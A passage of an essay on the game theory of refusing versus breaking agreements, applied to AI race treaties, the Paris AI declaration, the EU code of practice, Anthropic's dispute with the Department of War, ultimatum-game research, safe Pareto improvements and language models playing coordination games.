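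A government can have ordinary reasons to refuse a deal and still hold back. It might object to the inspectors, or want to stay free to resume if a rival makes a breakthrough.

Theorists disagree about how well restraint without an agreement works. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm that pauses alone can still count on some benefit, because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster that would end its profits. They use this to put an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date, whichever equilibrium the firms are in.

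Gan is less encouraging about countries. A leader that stops alone has more time than its lead suggests, because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. In his example, learning from the leader accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. But the leader must eventually resume or fall behind. If its government instead caps the risk its companies may run each month while the follower races, the leader is less likely to cause a catastrophe. Yet the cap can raise the overall chance of one, because the follower can catch up when AI is at its most dangerous. So a country that refuses a treaty and sincerely promises to be careful on its own may still increase the danger.

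### When refusal is not defection

A refusal leaves the other side no worse off than before if it meets three independent conditions: it is open, it comes before anyone has relied on the agreement, and it returns both sides to where they would be without a deal.

A refusal does the same damage as a breach if the other parties don't know about it. In Sabien's story, Blake had promised nothing, but he hurt the other hunters by going after a rabbit without telling them. A government that approves a treaty it does not intend to apply puts its rival in the same position as those hunters.

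The timing of a refusal matters because the other side may start to adjust before the agreement is final. Suppose the second country slows down while it waits for a signature, and the first then refuses. If the second needs half the race to get back up to speed, and payoffs build up evenly, it ends up halfway between 1.4 and 3, at 2.2. That is 0.8 less than if the two had never negotiated. Who should bear that loss depends on what the first country said. If it called the signature a formality, it has a strong reason to compensate its rival. If it had warned that it was undecided, the second country slowed down at its own risk.

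Even an early and open refusal may not return everyone to the no-deal point, because the others may go ahead without the refuser.

### When the others go ahead

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, points out in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) that the theory of repeated games uses "defection" both for failing to comply with an agreement and for failing to join one. International law requires countries to comply with the treaties they have joined, but doesn't require them to join. The compliance rule comes from custom and is written into the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* notes.

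In practice, a country that stays out of a deal can do as much damage as one that cheats on it. Barrett's model is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a small example of it with invented numbers, five countries each decide whether to restrain their AI development. Each country that does so makes all five, itself included, safer by 2, and gives up either 3 or 9.

| | Restraint costs 3 | Restraint costs 9 |
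|---|---|---|
| All five hold back | 7 each | 1 each |
| Nobody holds back | 0 each | 0 each |
| Four hold back and one doesn't | 5 each, and 8 for the fifth | −1 each, and 8 for the fifth |

When restraint means giving up 9, the other four would lose by going ahead without the fifth, so an open refusal ends the treaty. Everyone then gets 0, including the refuser, who could have had 1. The fifth country can get 8 only by signing and cheating, which would leave the others with −1 each.

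When each country that restrains itself gives up 3, the other four still gain by going ahead without the fifth. The fifth country gets 8 by staying out, which is more than the 7 it would get by joining. The others get 5 each, exactly as they would if it had signed and cheated. The fifth country is free-riding, because it benefits from the others' restraint without restraining itself. But the four are better off than they would be with no treaty, and they know the fifth hasn't joined, so they have less to complain about than the victims of a secret breach.

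They could threaten to abandon the treaty unless the fifth country joins, but each would lose 5 by carrying out the threat, so the fifth has little reason to believe it. For the same reason, a fourth country is tempted to leave, and then a third. Another departure would end the agreement only once two members are left, because one country holding back alone gets −1. The treaty therefore settles at two members, who get 1 each, while the three outsiders get 4 each.

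So all five cooperate when full cooperation would produce a total gain of 5, but only two do when it would produce 35. Barrett proves more generally that the more there is to gain from full cooperation, the fewer countries can sustain cooperation, because the remaining members would lose too much by punishing a country that leaves.

Free-riding is a serious problem for climate treaties, which involve almost 200 countries. It may be less serious for an agreement on the most advanced AI, because only a few countries can build it and one refusal could make restraint pointless for the rest. In the RAND model, one country racing is enough to cause the full shared harm, so the other races too and there is no restraint to free-ride on. If the danger grows with each additional developer, as in the five-country example, free-riding becomes possible.

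Barrett also argues that a treaty that deters countries from staying out needs nothing more to deter cheating, since the worst a member can do is behave as if it had left. This assumes that the other members notice and respond. If a country ran a secret AI programme, the others could go on holding back for months longer than if it had left openly, so an AI treaty would still need inspectors.

Countries can free-ride even when all of them have joined a treaty. Barrett writes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that negotiators who want every country to join may weaken the terms until each is willing to sign, which leaves all the members doing too little. He thinks such a "broad but shallow" treaty is sometimes the best available, particularly when each country's costs fall as more join.

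### Making the treaty depend on who joins

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries ratify them. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why countries that would like to free-ride accept a clause that makes free-riding harder.

In the example where each country loses 3 by restraining itself, suppose the treaty takes effect only if all five countries join. A country that stays out then gets 0 instead of 8, so it does better to join and get 7. Staying out is now refusal rather than free-riding, because it returns everyone to the no-deal point. Each country gives up the chance to free-ride in exchange for the assurance that no other country can.

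A clause that requires only four countries to sign leaves room for one outsider, who gets 8 while the members get 5. Each country would like to be that outsider, so they may wait a long time for one another to sign. Carraro and colleagues nevertheless find that when countries set the minimum themselves, they can settle on one that covers only some of them.

The weakness of requiring every country to join is that it gives each one a veto. If one country refuses, the other four would each gain 5 by waiving the clause, so a country that expects them to waive it will stay out after all. Barrett takes this kind of renegotiation seriously because it is common in practice. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, renegotiated it several times in about a decade.

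The Montreal Protocol deterred free-riding in another way, by restricting trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside it. Each country then wanted to join if enough others did, so the decision to join resembled a stag hunt even though cutting production was a prisoner's dilemma. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties deterred it by hinting at trade restrictions. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such deterrent. An AI agreement could deter free-riding in a similar way by letting members buy advanced chips only from one another.

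Barrett thinks such sanctions are acceptable only against free-riders. A country that damages the ozone layer but gains nothing from protecting it is not free-riding, and forcing it to pay for the others' efforts would be unfair. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by covering developing countries' costs. By the same principle, an AI treaty's members would have no good reason to punish a country that refused to sign but developed AI no faster than they did.

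### Leaving after others have relied on the deal

*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* reports an argument by Hovi and colleagues that a treaty has to give countries separate incentives to ratify it, to stay in it, and to comply with it. Without the corresponding incentive, a country may refuse to join, withdraw, or break the terms while still a member.

Barrett explains that a country can legally withdraw from a treaty, and stop complying with it, if it gives enough notice. But the notice the treaty requires may be too short to protect the other members. If another member needs two months to restart its AI programme, two months' notice lets it rejoin the race when the leaver does. With only a week's notice, it holds back alone for most of those two months, as it would after a breach.

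Even long notice can't undo some kinds of reliance. A country that has destroyed chips or lost its best researchers to other work starts the new race from behind. Plan A's provision for destroying new chips is meant to address this by bringing both sides closer to where they started. The country that leaves could also pay for what its partner gave up.

The reason for leaving a deal also matters. A country that withdraws because it caught its partner cheating doesn't take away anything the partner was entitled to.

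### Bluffs and disputed baselines

Some refusals are bluffs. In the example at the start of this section, a country willing to accept 6 might refuse in the hope of a side payment of 1. If the bluff works, it gets 7 and its rival gets 5. If talks collapse, both get 3. Bluffing is worthwhile only if it is more than 75% likely to work, and if it fails, each side gets 3 less than if the country had accepted. The rival is still no worse off than it would have been without negotiations, so a failed bluff isn't a breach, but it is dishonest.

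An outsider can't easily tell a bluff from a sincere refusal. One test is to offer what the refuser says is missing. A government that sincerely objects to weak inspections should become more willing to sign when the inspections improve. If it finds a new objection each time, it is probably holding out for something else, though the improvements may also not be real.

Honest parties can also disagree about what the no-deal point is. Suppose both countries have held back for a year without a treaty. One then declines to put this in writing and accelerates, and a race follows. The refuser may say that its rival gets 3, as it would in any race, while the rival may say that it was on course for 6 and lost half of that.

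The rival has a point, but its complaint is about the acceleration, not the refusal to sign. The complaint is more serious if the rival had good reason to expect the restraint to last. If the two governments had exchanged assurances, speeding up without warning would be close to a breach.

A reasonable baseline is what each side would have done if nobody had proposed the agreement. Nobody can observe that, so each side can claim the version that suits it. A public record of what each side was doing before the talks began would at least narrow the disagreement.

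### Terms that harm outsiders

A party doesn't need a special excuse to refuse a deal that is worse for it than no deal, such as the one that left the follower with a 20% chance of losing 20. Some deals benefit everyone who signs them but harm other people.

Cooperation between two parties can harm others. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, two guilty suspects "cooperate" by staying silent, and the public is worse off when they get off lightly. Cartels can also harm the public. Suppose two AI companies earn 3 each and could earn 5 each by agreeing to raise their prices, which would cost their customers 6. A company that refuses the deal denies its rival a gain of 2 but saves the customers 6.

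Even breaking an agreement can help outsiders. A company that joins a cartel and then secretly undercuts it deceives its rival, but its customers pay less. The distinction between refusal and breach therefore concerns how the parties treat each other and doesn't settle whether the agreement should exist. Barrett also warns against carelessly applying his theory of treaties to companies. Companies can enforce a legal contract in court, and if their cooperation is illegal, they may be unable to negotiate openly.

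An agreement to slow AI development could both help and harm outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits. Their model can't show whether these critics are right, because it includes only the two firms' profits.

Suppose a slowdown costs the public 6 in higher prices and delayed products, and a disaster would cost it 100. If the slowdown cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 2%, it saves the public 8 on average, which is more than the 6 it costs, so a company that refuses to take part harms the public. If it cuts the chance only to 7%, it saves just 3, and refusing helps the public. A company that says it is refusing to join a cartel for the public's sake should therefore also say how dangerous it thinks the technology is.

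### The Paris declaration

The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration issued at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. According to the Law Gazette, 60 national governments signed it, including China's, along with the European Union and the African Union.

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that the government objected because the declaration lacked "practical clarity" about global governance and didn't deal with "harder questions" about security, so on this account the terms were too weak.

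The American government gave no formal reason. But Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports. This suggests that the United States found the terms too strong, or thought they might lead to terms that were. Recording both countries' choices as "defect" in a game would hide that they wanted opposite changes.

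Critics thought Britain had made a mistake. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, titled its statement *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023 and hoped to lead on AI safety, so it may well have lost some influence by refusing. But a government's signature means little if it will sign a text it considers inadequate.

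Both refusals were open, and nobody had yet acted on the declaration. It went ahead without them, which made free-riding possible, but the signatories had promised so little that there was hardly anything to free-ride on. If they had accepted real limits on their AI companies, the American refusal would have mattered much more, because so many of the leading developers are American.

The British explanation would be more convincing if Britain had then proposed something stricter, because refusing a weak agreement doesn't show that a country would have signed a strong one.

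### The EU code of practice

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025) says that 13 independent experts drew it up, and that signatories must publish summaries of their training material and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In return, they get more certainty about whether they are obeying the Act.

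Meta declined to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan said that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. OpenAI had said a week earlier that it would sign because it considered the code a workable way to meet the EU's rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The two companies disagreed about whether the code made their legal position clearer.

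xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, refused only part of the code. At the end of July, it said it would sign the chapter on safety and security, but it objected to other parts, especially the copyright rules. A company with a specific objection can often do this when the terms come in separable chapters, and it tells the other side much more than a flat refusal does.

Neither company broke a promise or escaped the law. The Act applies to them whether or not they sign the code, so their no-deal point is the Act without the code, and they have to show that they comply in some other way.

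Whether Meta was free-riding depends on whether Kaplan's second complaint, that the code goes far beyond the Act, is right. If it is, Meta has a better reason for refusing but also looks more like a free-rider, because it avoids a real burden that its rivals have accepted and shares in any public trust in AI that their efforts create. If the code only spells out what the Act already requires, Meta avoids little work by staying out.

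BABL AI's *Meta Refuses to Sign EU’s AI Code, Citing Legal Overreach* (2025) reports that, according to EU officials, companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny. Closer scrutiny is reasonable if regulators need it to check a company that hasn't used the standard method of showing compliance. But if they investigated Meta more harshly than its conduct justified, the voluntary code would become compulsory in practice.

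### Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) was about an existing contract. The Department was already using Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, including on classified networks, when it demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic accept broader terms.

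In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive says the Department would contract only with companies that agreed to "any lawful use" of their models (Amodei, 2026). He refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He argues that such surveillance may be legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He says fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential for defence, but today's models are not reliable enough for them.

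The Department said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing people from targeting decisions, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). On this view, Anthropic was risking a useful contract to prevent things nobody planned to do. The phrase "any lawful use" also implies that the law, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do with a product. Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the Department and says Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

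If the Department really planned neither use, it should have lost little by excluding both in writing. But Fortune suggests that the two sides may have defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently, in which case an exclusion might have ruled out something the Department did want. Anthropic said that new contract language, "framed as compromise", came with legal wording that would have let the Department ignore the safeguards at will.

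Anthropic refused openly and, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), said it was not walking away from the negotiations. The Department's reliance on Claude is a harder question, because it was using Claude for important work and a sudden withdrawal could have disrupted military operations. But Anthropic refused the new terms without withdrawing its product. Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude with the two exceptions in place and, if the Department preferred another supplier, to help it switch.

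Amodei's argument depends on what the existing contracts covered. He says that Anthropic's contracts with the Department had never included either use. If so, Anthropic was offering to continue on the existing terms, and the Department was asking for a change. The Department was free to ask, and Amodei accepts that it may choose suppliers who share its views. It also had alternatives. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, reported that the Department had already signed an agreement with xAI and was close to one with Google.

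Losing the contract would have been an ordinary result of failing to agree, but the Department also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Amodei says the government had never done to an American company, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. Either step would have left Anthropic worse off than losing a customer. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that Claude is essential to it. The Department could reply that depending on a supplier that can restrict military operations is itself a risk. That would be a reason to find another supplier, but it is harder to see how it would justify forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude.

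Amodei presents the refusal partly as protection for outsiders, the Americans whom the government might watch. How much it protected them depends on what the Department intended and what its other suppliers would allow. If a rival's model could do the same work without the exceptions, the refusal would keep Anthropic from taking part in mass surveillance but would not prevent that surveillance.

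## How to turn down unfair terms without losing every deal

A party with good reason to refuse a deal may still lose by refusing it. The leader and follower get 4 and 2 without a deal and have 12 to share with one. If the follower accepts anything above 2, a leader that knows this has no reason to offer more than 2.01. But if the follower refuses anything below 6 and the leader thinks the Nash split of 7 and 5 is fair, the two give up a surplus of 6 over a difference of 1.

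Economists study this problem with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of some money. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount possible.

### How people respond to low offers

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment on the game in 1982. German students divided sums of 4 to 10 marks. The most common offer was half the sum, and the average was 37%. When the same students played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and responders refused more often.

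Later results are similar. In 2004, Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined the results of 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders refused 16% of offers. Responders typically turn down about half of offers below 20%. Proposers may therefore make generous offers out of prudence rather than kindness. A proposer who offers 20% and is refused half the time keeps 40% of the money on average, while one who offers 40% keeps 54% if nine in ten responders accept.

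People are less willing to refuse a low offer when more money is at stake. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in north-east India with stakes of up to about 1,600 hours' pay, and at that level hardly anyone turned down even a low offer. A government may likewise accept a poor share of a very valuable agreement.

Standards also differ between societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies around 2000. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, where only one responder refused, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders often refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and relied more on cooperation outside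 the family.

Researchers disagree about why people refuse low offers. In 2003, Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found evidence that fairness is one reason. In their experiment, proposers could offer either 2 out of 10 or one alternative. Responders refused the 2 44% of the time when the alternative was an equal split, and only 9% of the time when it was to offer nothing. They apparently judged the proposer's choice as well as the amount. But 18% refused even when the proposer had no choice, so some people seem to dislike the inequality itself.

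Spite explains some refusals too. Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues reported in 2014 that some people who refuse low offers give nothing when they can divide the money as they like, so they can hardly be defending equal shares. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested a version in which a refusal cost the responder money but left the proposer's share untouched, and roughly a third of responders still refused unfair offers. Neither spite nor a dislike of inequality fits this result, and these responders may have been protecting their self-respect.

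A reputation for refusing is also useful. In an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, more than 80% of responders raised the lowest offer they would accept when future proposers could learn about it. People also refuse in anonymous one-shot games, where a reputation can't help them, though they may be following habits from ordinary life. People can have more than one motive for refusing, but a proposer deciding what to offer only needs to know how likely a refusal is.

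### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

A responder who thinks 5 out of 10 is fair could refuse everything below 5. That removes any reason to offer less, but the responder also gets nothing from a proposer who sincerely believes 4 is fair.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested a compromise in which a party accepts an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one.

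In his example, two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 5, P = 2 and S = 0. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. The first program treats 12 each as fair, while the second treats 11 for the first and 13 for itself as fair. If the first accepted that split, every program it met would have a reason to demand the same. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second, because the second then gets less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing to an equal split. The second can accept this too, because the first gets less than the 11 the second would have conceded. Together they lose 3 of the 24 possible points, but each still gets more than 8.

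In the ultimatum game, a responder can get the same effect by leaving the decision to chance. Yudkowsky later described this version in a work of fiction, where children learn it as a lesson. If the proposer wants to keep k and the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer expects p × k. To keep that below the 5 the proposer would get from an equal split, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/k. The limit is 71.4% for an offer of 3 (k = 7) and 83.3% for an offer of 4 (k = 6).

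| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 83% | 4.98 | 3.32 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 71% | 4.97 | 2.13 | 2.90 |
| 2 | 62% | 4.96 | 1.24 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 55% | 4.95 | 0.55 | 4.50 |

A proposer who knows the rule and wants only money offers 5. A proposer who sincerely believes a lower offer is fair still gets a deal more often than not, and when that happens the responder gets something instead of nothing.

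The closer the two parties' standards of fairness are, the less they lose. Talks fail about 2% of the time if the proposer thinks a fair offer is 4.90, about 17% if it is 4, and about 29% if it is 3. In *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, Demski likewise concludes that parties with incompatible standards can't reach the Pareto frontier, but get nearer to it as their standards converge.

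An offer of 4 leaves the proposer only 0.02 worse off than an equal split would, but it leaves the responder 1.68 worse off. The rule removes the reward for making low offers but doesn't compensate responders who receive them.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful rule, under which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. The two programs would get 11 and 12, wasting only 1 point. Another commenter objected that the second program would get 12 whether it thought the first deserved 11 or 9, so it could punish the first, or threaten to, without losing any points itself. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a program that sets a harsher standard always loses something, even if only a little.

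### What the rule needs in order to work

The rule doesn't determine what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes that each side already has an answer. A responder could therefore announce that 8 out of 10 is fair and apply the rule to that figure. The proposer would then expect less than 2 from any lower offer, so it would do best to offer 8. A proposer that considers 5 fair can defend itself by offering 8 only 62% of the time. The greedy responder then expects 4.96 and gains nothing by its claim, but the proposer expects only 1.24.

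How often a responder should reject unfair offers also depends on how many others accept anything. Suppose one responder in ten does, and proposers can't tell which. An offer of 1 now earns a proposer 5.36 on average, more than an equal split would. To deter that offer, the other nine have to accept it about 50% of the time instead of 55%. Yudkowsky argues in the same discussion that the penalty has to be steep enough that a few exploitable parties don't make exploitation worthwhile.

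A proposer who can try again is harder to deter. If the responder makes a fresh draw each time, a proposer who offers 3 twice has a 92% chance of getting a deal and an expected payoff of 6.41. To prevent this, the responder has to draw once and stick to the result, which is difficult when the result is to refuse, because 3 is still available and refusing it leaves the responder with nothing.

The other side also has to know the rule beforehand, because a single refusal looks the same whether the responder refuses such offers 29% of the time or always, and a single acceptance looks like weakness. Two programs that can inspect each other's code could verify the odds. Two governments could hardly settle a treaty with a public lottery, but they could reduce the size of the deal instead. A country offered 3 out of every 10 could sign for 71% of the proposed period. Everyone could see the reduction,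 and if the benefits arrive evenly, both sides would get the same payoffs as in the table.

Private information causes deals to fail even between honest parties with the same standard of fairness. Suppose the responder believes there is 10 to divide, but the proposer has a hidden cost of 2, so there is only 8. The proposer offers a fair 4. The responder thinks the proposer is keeping 6, and refuses 17% of the time. If the total is actually 14 and the responder still believes it is 10, an offer of 5 looks fair, so the responder always accepts and the proposer keeps 9. Proposers therefore have a reason to understate the total, and an honest one has trouble proving that the total is small. Countries that disagree about the dangers of AI face the same difficulty, because each estimates a different surplus to divide.

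### Agents that learn different standards

Two parties can be impartial and still disagree about which principle to use when choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this "normative disagreement". In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), they studied it in AI agents that different owners train separately and then release to deal with each other.

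Their simplest example is a lopsided pub game. The players get 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they don't match. The first option has the higher total, the second is better for whoever is worse off, and tossing a coin between them gives averages of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. Each choice follows from a respectable principle, but impartiality does rule out some demands. If the options gave 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, no impartial principle would favour the second.

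Stastny and colleagues trained some simple learning agents with a method that takes account of how the other agent learns. They trained others with a version of tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates until it detects defection and then punishes it. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, like the prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In lopsided bargaining games, agents did slightly worse with separately trained partners that followed the same principle, and much worse with partners that followed a different one.

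In one game, players moved around a grid collecting coins, and the most productive arrangement favoured one of them. Some tit-for-tat agents had no category for a partner that cooperated by a different standard, so when a partner tried to make the outcome more equal, they classified this as defection and punished it.

The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable principles instead of one. If an agent detects that its partner is following a different principle, it picks again from its set. It punishes only real defection. In the lopsided pub game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets shared no principle.

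The drawback of flexibility is that an agent that accepts two principles ends up following whichever one a rigid partner insists on. Yudkowsky's rule would limit this, but both players would get considerably less. Suppose a player who thinks it fair to get 4 while the other gets 1 meets a player who insists on 2 each. To give the second player no reason to insist, the first has to accept in fewer than half the rounds, so both average just under 1 at best. That is still better than the nothing they get if neither compromises.

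These were small agents in simple games, and they knew each other's payoffs. In real negotiations, an agent would find it harder to tell whether a principle is held sincerely or only because it is convenient.

### Commitment races

A party can try to avoid exploitation by making itself unable to accept less than a set amount. Suppose two countries have 10 to divide, and each can pass an irreversible law that forbids its negotiators from accepting less than 6.

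| | Second stays flexible | Second commits |
|---|---|---|
| **First stays flexible** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **First commits** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

This is the game of chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other to see who will swerve. Committing is the better choice if the chance that the other side will commit is below 20%. It works best when the other side sees the commitment in time to give way, so each side wants to go first. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, named this problem the "commitment race" in 2019. In its hurry, a side may bind itself before it has found out what the other wants or has already done, and if both laws pass in the same week, both countries get nothing.

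AI agents could make such races faster. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that if agents can verify each other's code, an aggressive commitment becomes more credible and so more attractive. The same transparency also lets agents verify cooperative commitments.

Yudkowsky's rule offers some protection. A country that demands 6 from a rival known to follow the rule expects only 4.98, so it has no reason to commit to that demand. But it has to know the rival's policy before it commits. If it has already bound itself because it believed the rival would fold, the rule can't deter it, and if both countries have bound themselves, neither can still follow the rule.

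### Making a failed bargain less harmful

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) changes what happens when the parties' demands clash, without changing the demands. In its example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert that lies between them. Each can demand the desert or refrain, but it raises an army either way, because an unarmed country risks invasion.

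| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts and has no idea what either commission will do. The parliaments could agree on a fixed division, but each might expect its own commission to win the desert and so reject any division the other would accept.

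Instead, the parliaments tell their commissions not to raise an army and to decide only whether to send the country's leader to demand the desert. If both leaders demand it, there is no war and each country gets 1. But each commission has to treat this result as if it were worth −3, perhaps because its parliament will cut its pay as much as it would after a war.

The commissions now face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same decisions. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country gets 1 instead of −3, and in every other case the payoffs are unchanged. This is a "safe Pareto improvement", a change that leaves nobody worse off however the original game would have gone, so neither parliament needs to know the odds of war to see that it can't lose. If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the equilibrium where both behave alike, each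 country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

The scheme has demanding conditions. The instructions must be public and binding, and each country's must take effect only if the other gives the same ones. Otherwise a country could secretly keep its army and invade. The commissions must not be able to make further commitments. They must ignore options that are always worse than another option, and play two games with the same structure in the same way.

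That last assumption is doubtful for people. Schelling showed that labels and context affect what people choose. For example, a commissioner who knows that nobody will die may be bolder than one who is risking a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of the game should include any context that matters, but then fewer games have the same structure. An AI agent that acts on the payoffs in its instructions might satisfy the assumption better than a human official.

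Some of the conditions can be relaxed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check afterwards from the players' actions, such as a promise not to use a certain weapon. Such promises are easier to police than instructions about how a commission should value each result.

Insisting on safety also rules out some good deals. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, without an agreement, one player gets 4 and the other gets 0, with an even chance of it going either way, so each averages 2. Agreeing to take 3 each would raise both players' averages, but it isn't safe, because whoever would have gotten 4 ends up with 3.

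### Objections to safe Pareto improvements

Several safe improvements may be available, and they may favour different sides. If one version of the desert agreement gives the land to Aliceland when both leaders demand it, and another divides it, the parliaments again face something like the pub game. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit this, but note that a country can accept whichever version the other prefers, since every version prevents the war. That is sensible when war is the main danger, though it encourages the other side to choose the version that suits it best.

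In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) looked for safe Pareto improvements in random two-player games of several sizes, with 50,000 games of each size. Allowing the players to pay each other made these improvements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make the choice among them more contentious, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

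Each party also has to want to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) considers programs that first bargain as they otherwise would, then renegotiate if that fails. Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player prefers to use a program that renegotiates, and none ends up with less than it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least. If the two countries with laws demanding 6 could renegotiate like this, and 6 was the most either could demand, each would get at least the 4 it would have got by giving in.

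But renegotiating after a clash may encourage tougher demands. Without renegotiation, in the equilibrium where both countries behave alike, each commits 20% of the time and averages 4.8. If renegotiation gives each country 4 after a clash and they still commit 20% of the time, the average rises to 4.96. However, a country that commits now gets 6 instead of 5 against a flexible rival, and 4 either way against a committed one. If both countries notice this and always commit, each gets 4, less than the 4.8 they averaged without renegotiation. A country therefore has reason to renegotiate only with a rival that would make the same demands even if it expected no renegotiation, and it may have no way to check this.

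Private information is a problem here too. In an earlier form of the idea, the "surrogate goal", a party defends itself against threats by adopting an extra goal that it didn't originally care about. It hopes that anyone who threatens it will target that goal instead, so that carrying out the threat does no real harm. Oesterheld proposed this in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side may know exactly how the two goals compare as targets. If the new goal is less attractive to threaten, it deflects nothing. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows that if the new goal is more attractive to threaten, the party's bargaining position gets worse.

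One scheme in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper keeps the full penalty for a clash. In their version of chicken, two drivers who both dare lose 9 each, and every other result gives the pair a total of 6. The drivers agree to write down their choices instead of driving. If both write "dare", nobody crashes, but together they pay 24 to an outsider, so each still ends up with −9. They sell the right to this payment in advance and share the proceeds. In the equilibrium where each dares one time in six, the right is worth two thirds of a point, and selling it raises their combined average from 5⅓ to 6. Neither driver has a new reason to dare, because a clash is as bad for them as before. The buyer must have no influence over the drivers, and someone has to make them pay, which would be hard if the drivers were two great powers.

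## How AI agents play coordination and bargaining games

Researchers have had AI agents play many of these games since at least 2023. The agents are language models, which are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and respond to written instructions called prompts. In a typical experiment, the prompt describes the game and the model picks an option. The researchers then add the result to the prompt and ask again. The payoffs are only points that the model reads about.

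### Stag hunts without messages

The broadest comparison comes from Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. It covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other five times per game. Nine more expensive models played once against each of several fixed strategies, such as always choosing the same option. Two of the games were stag hunts:

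| Version | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Risky | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 75% |

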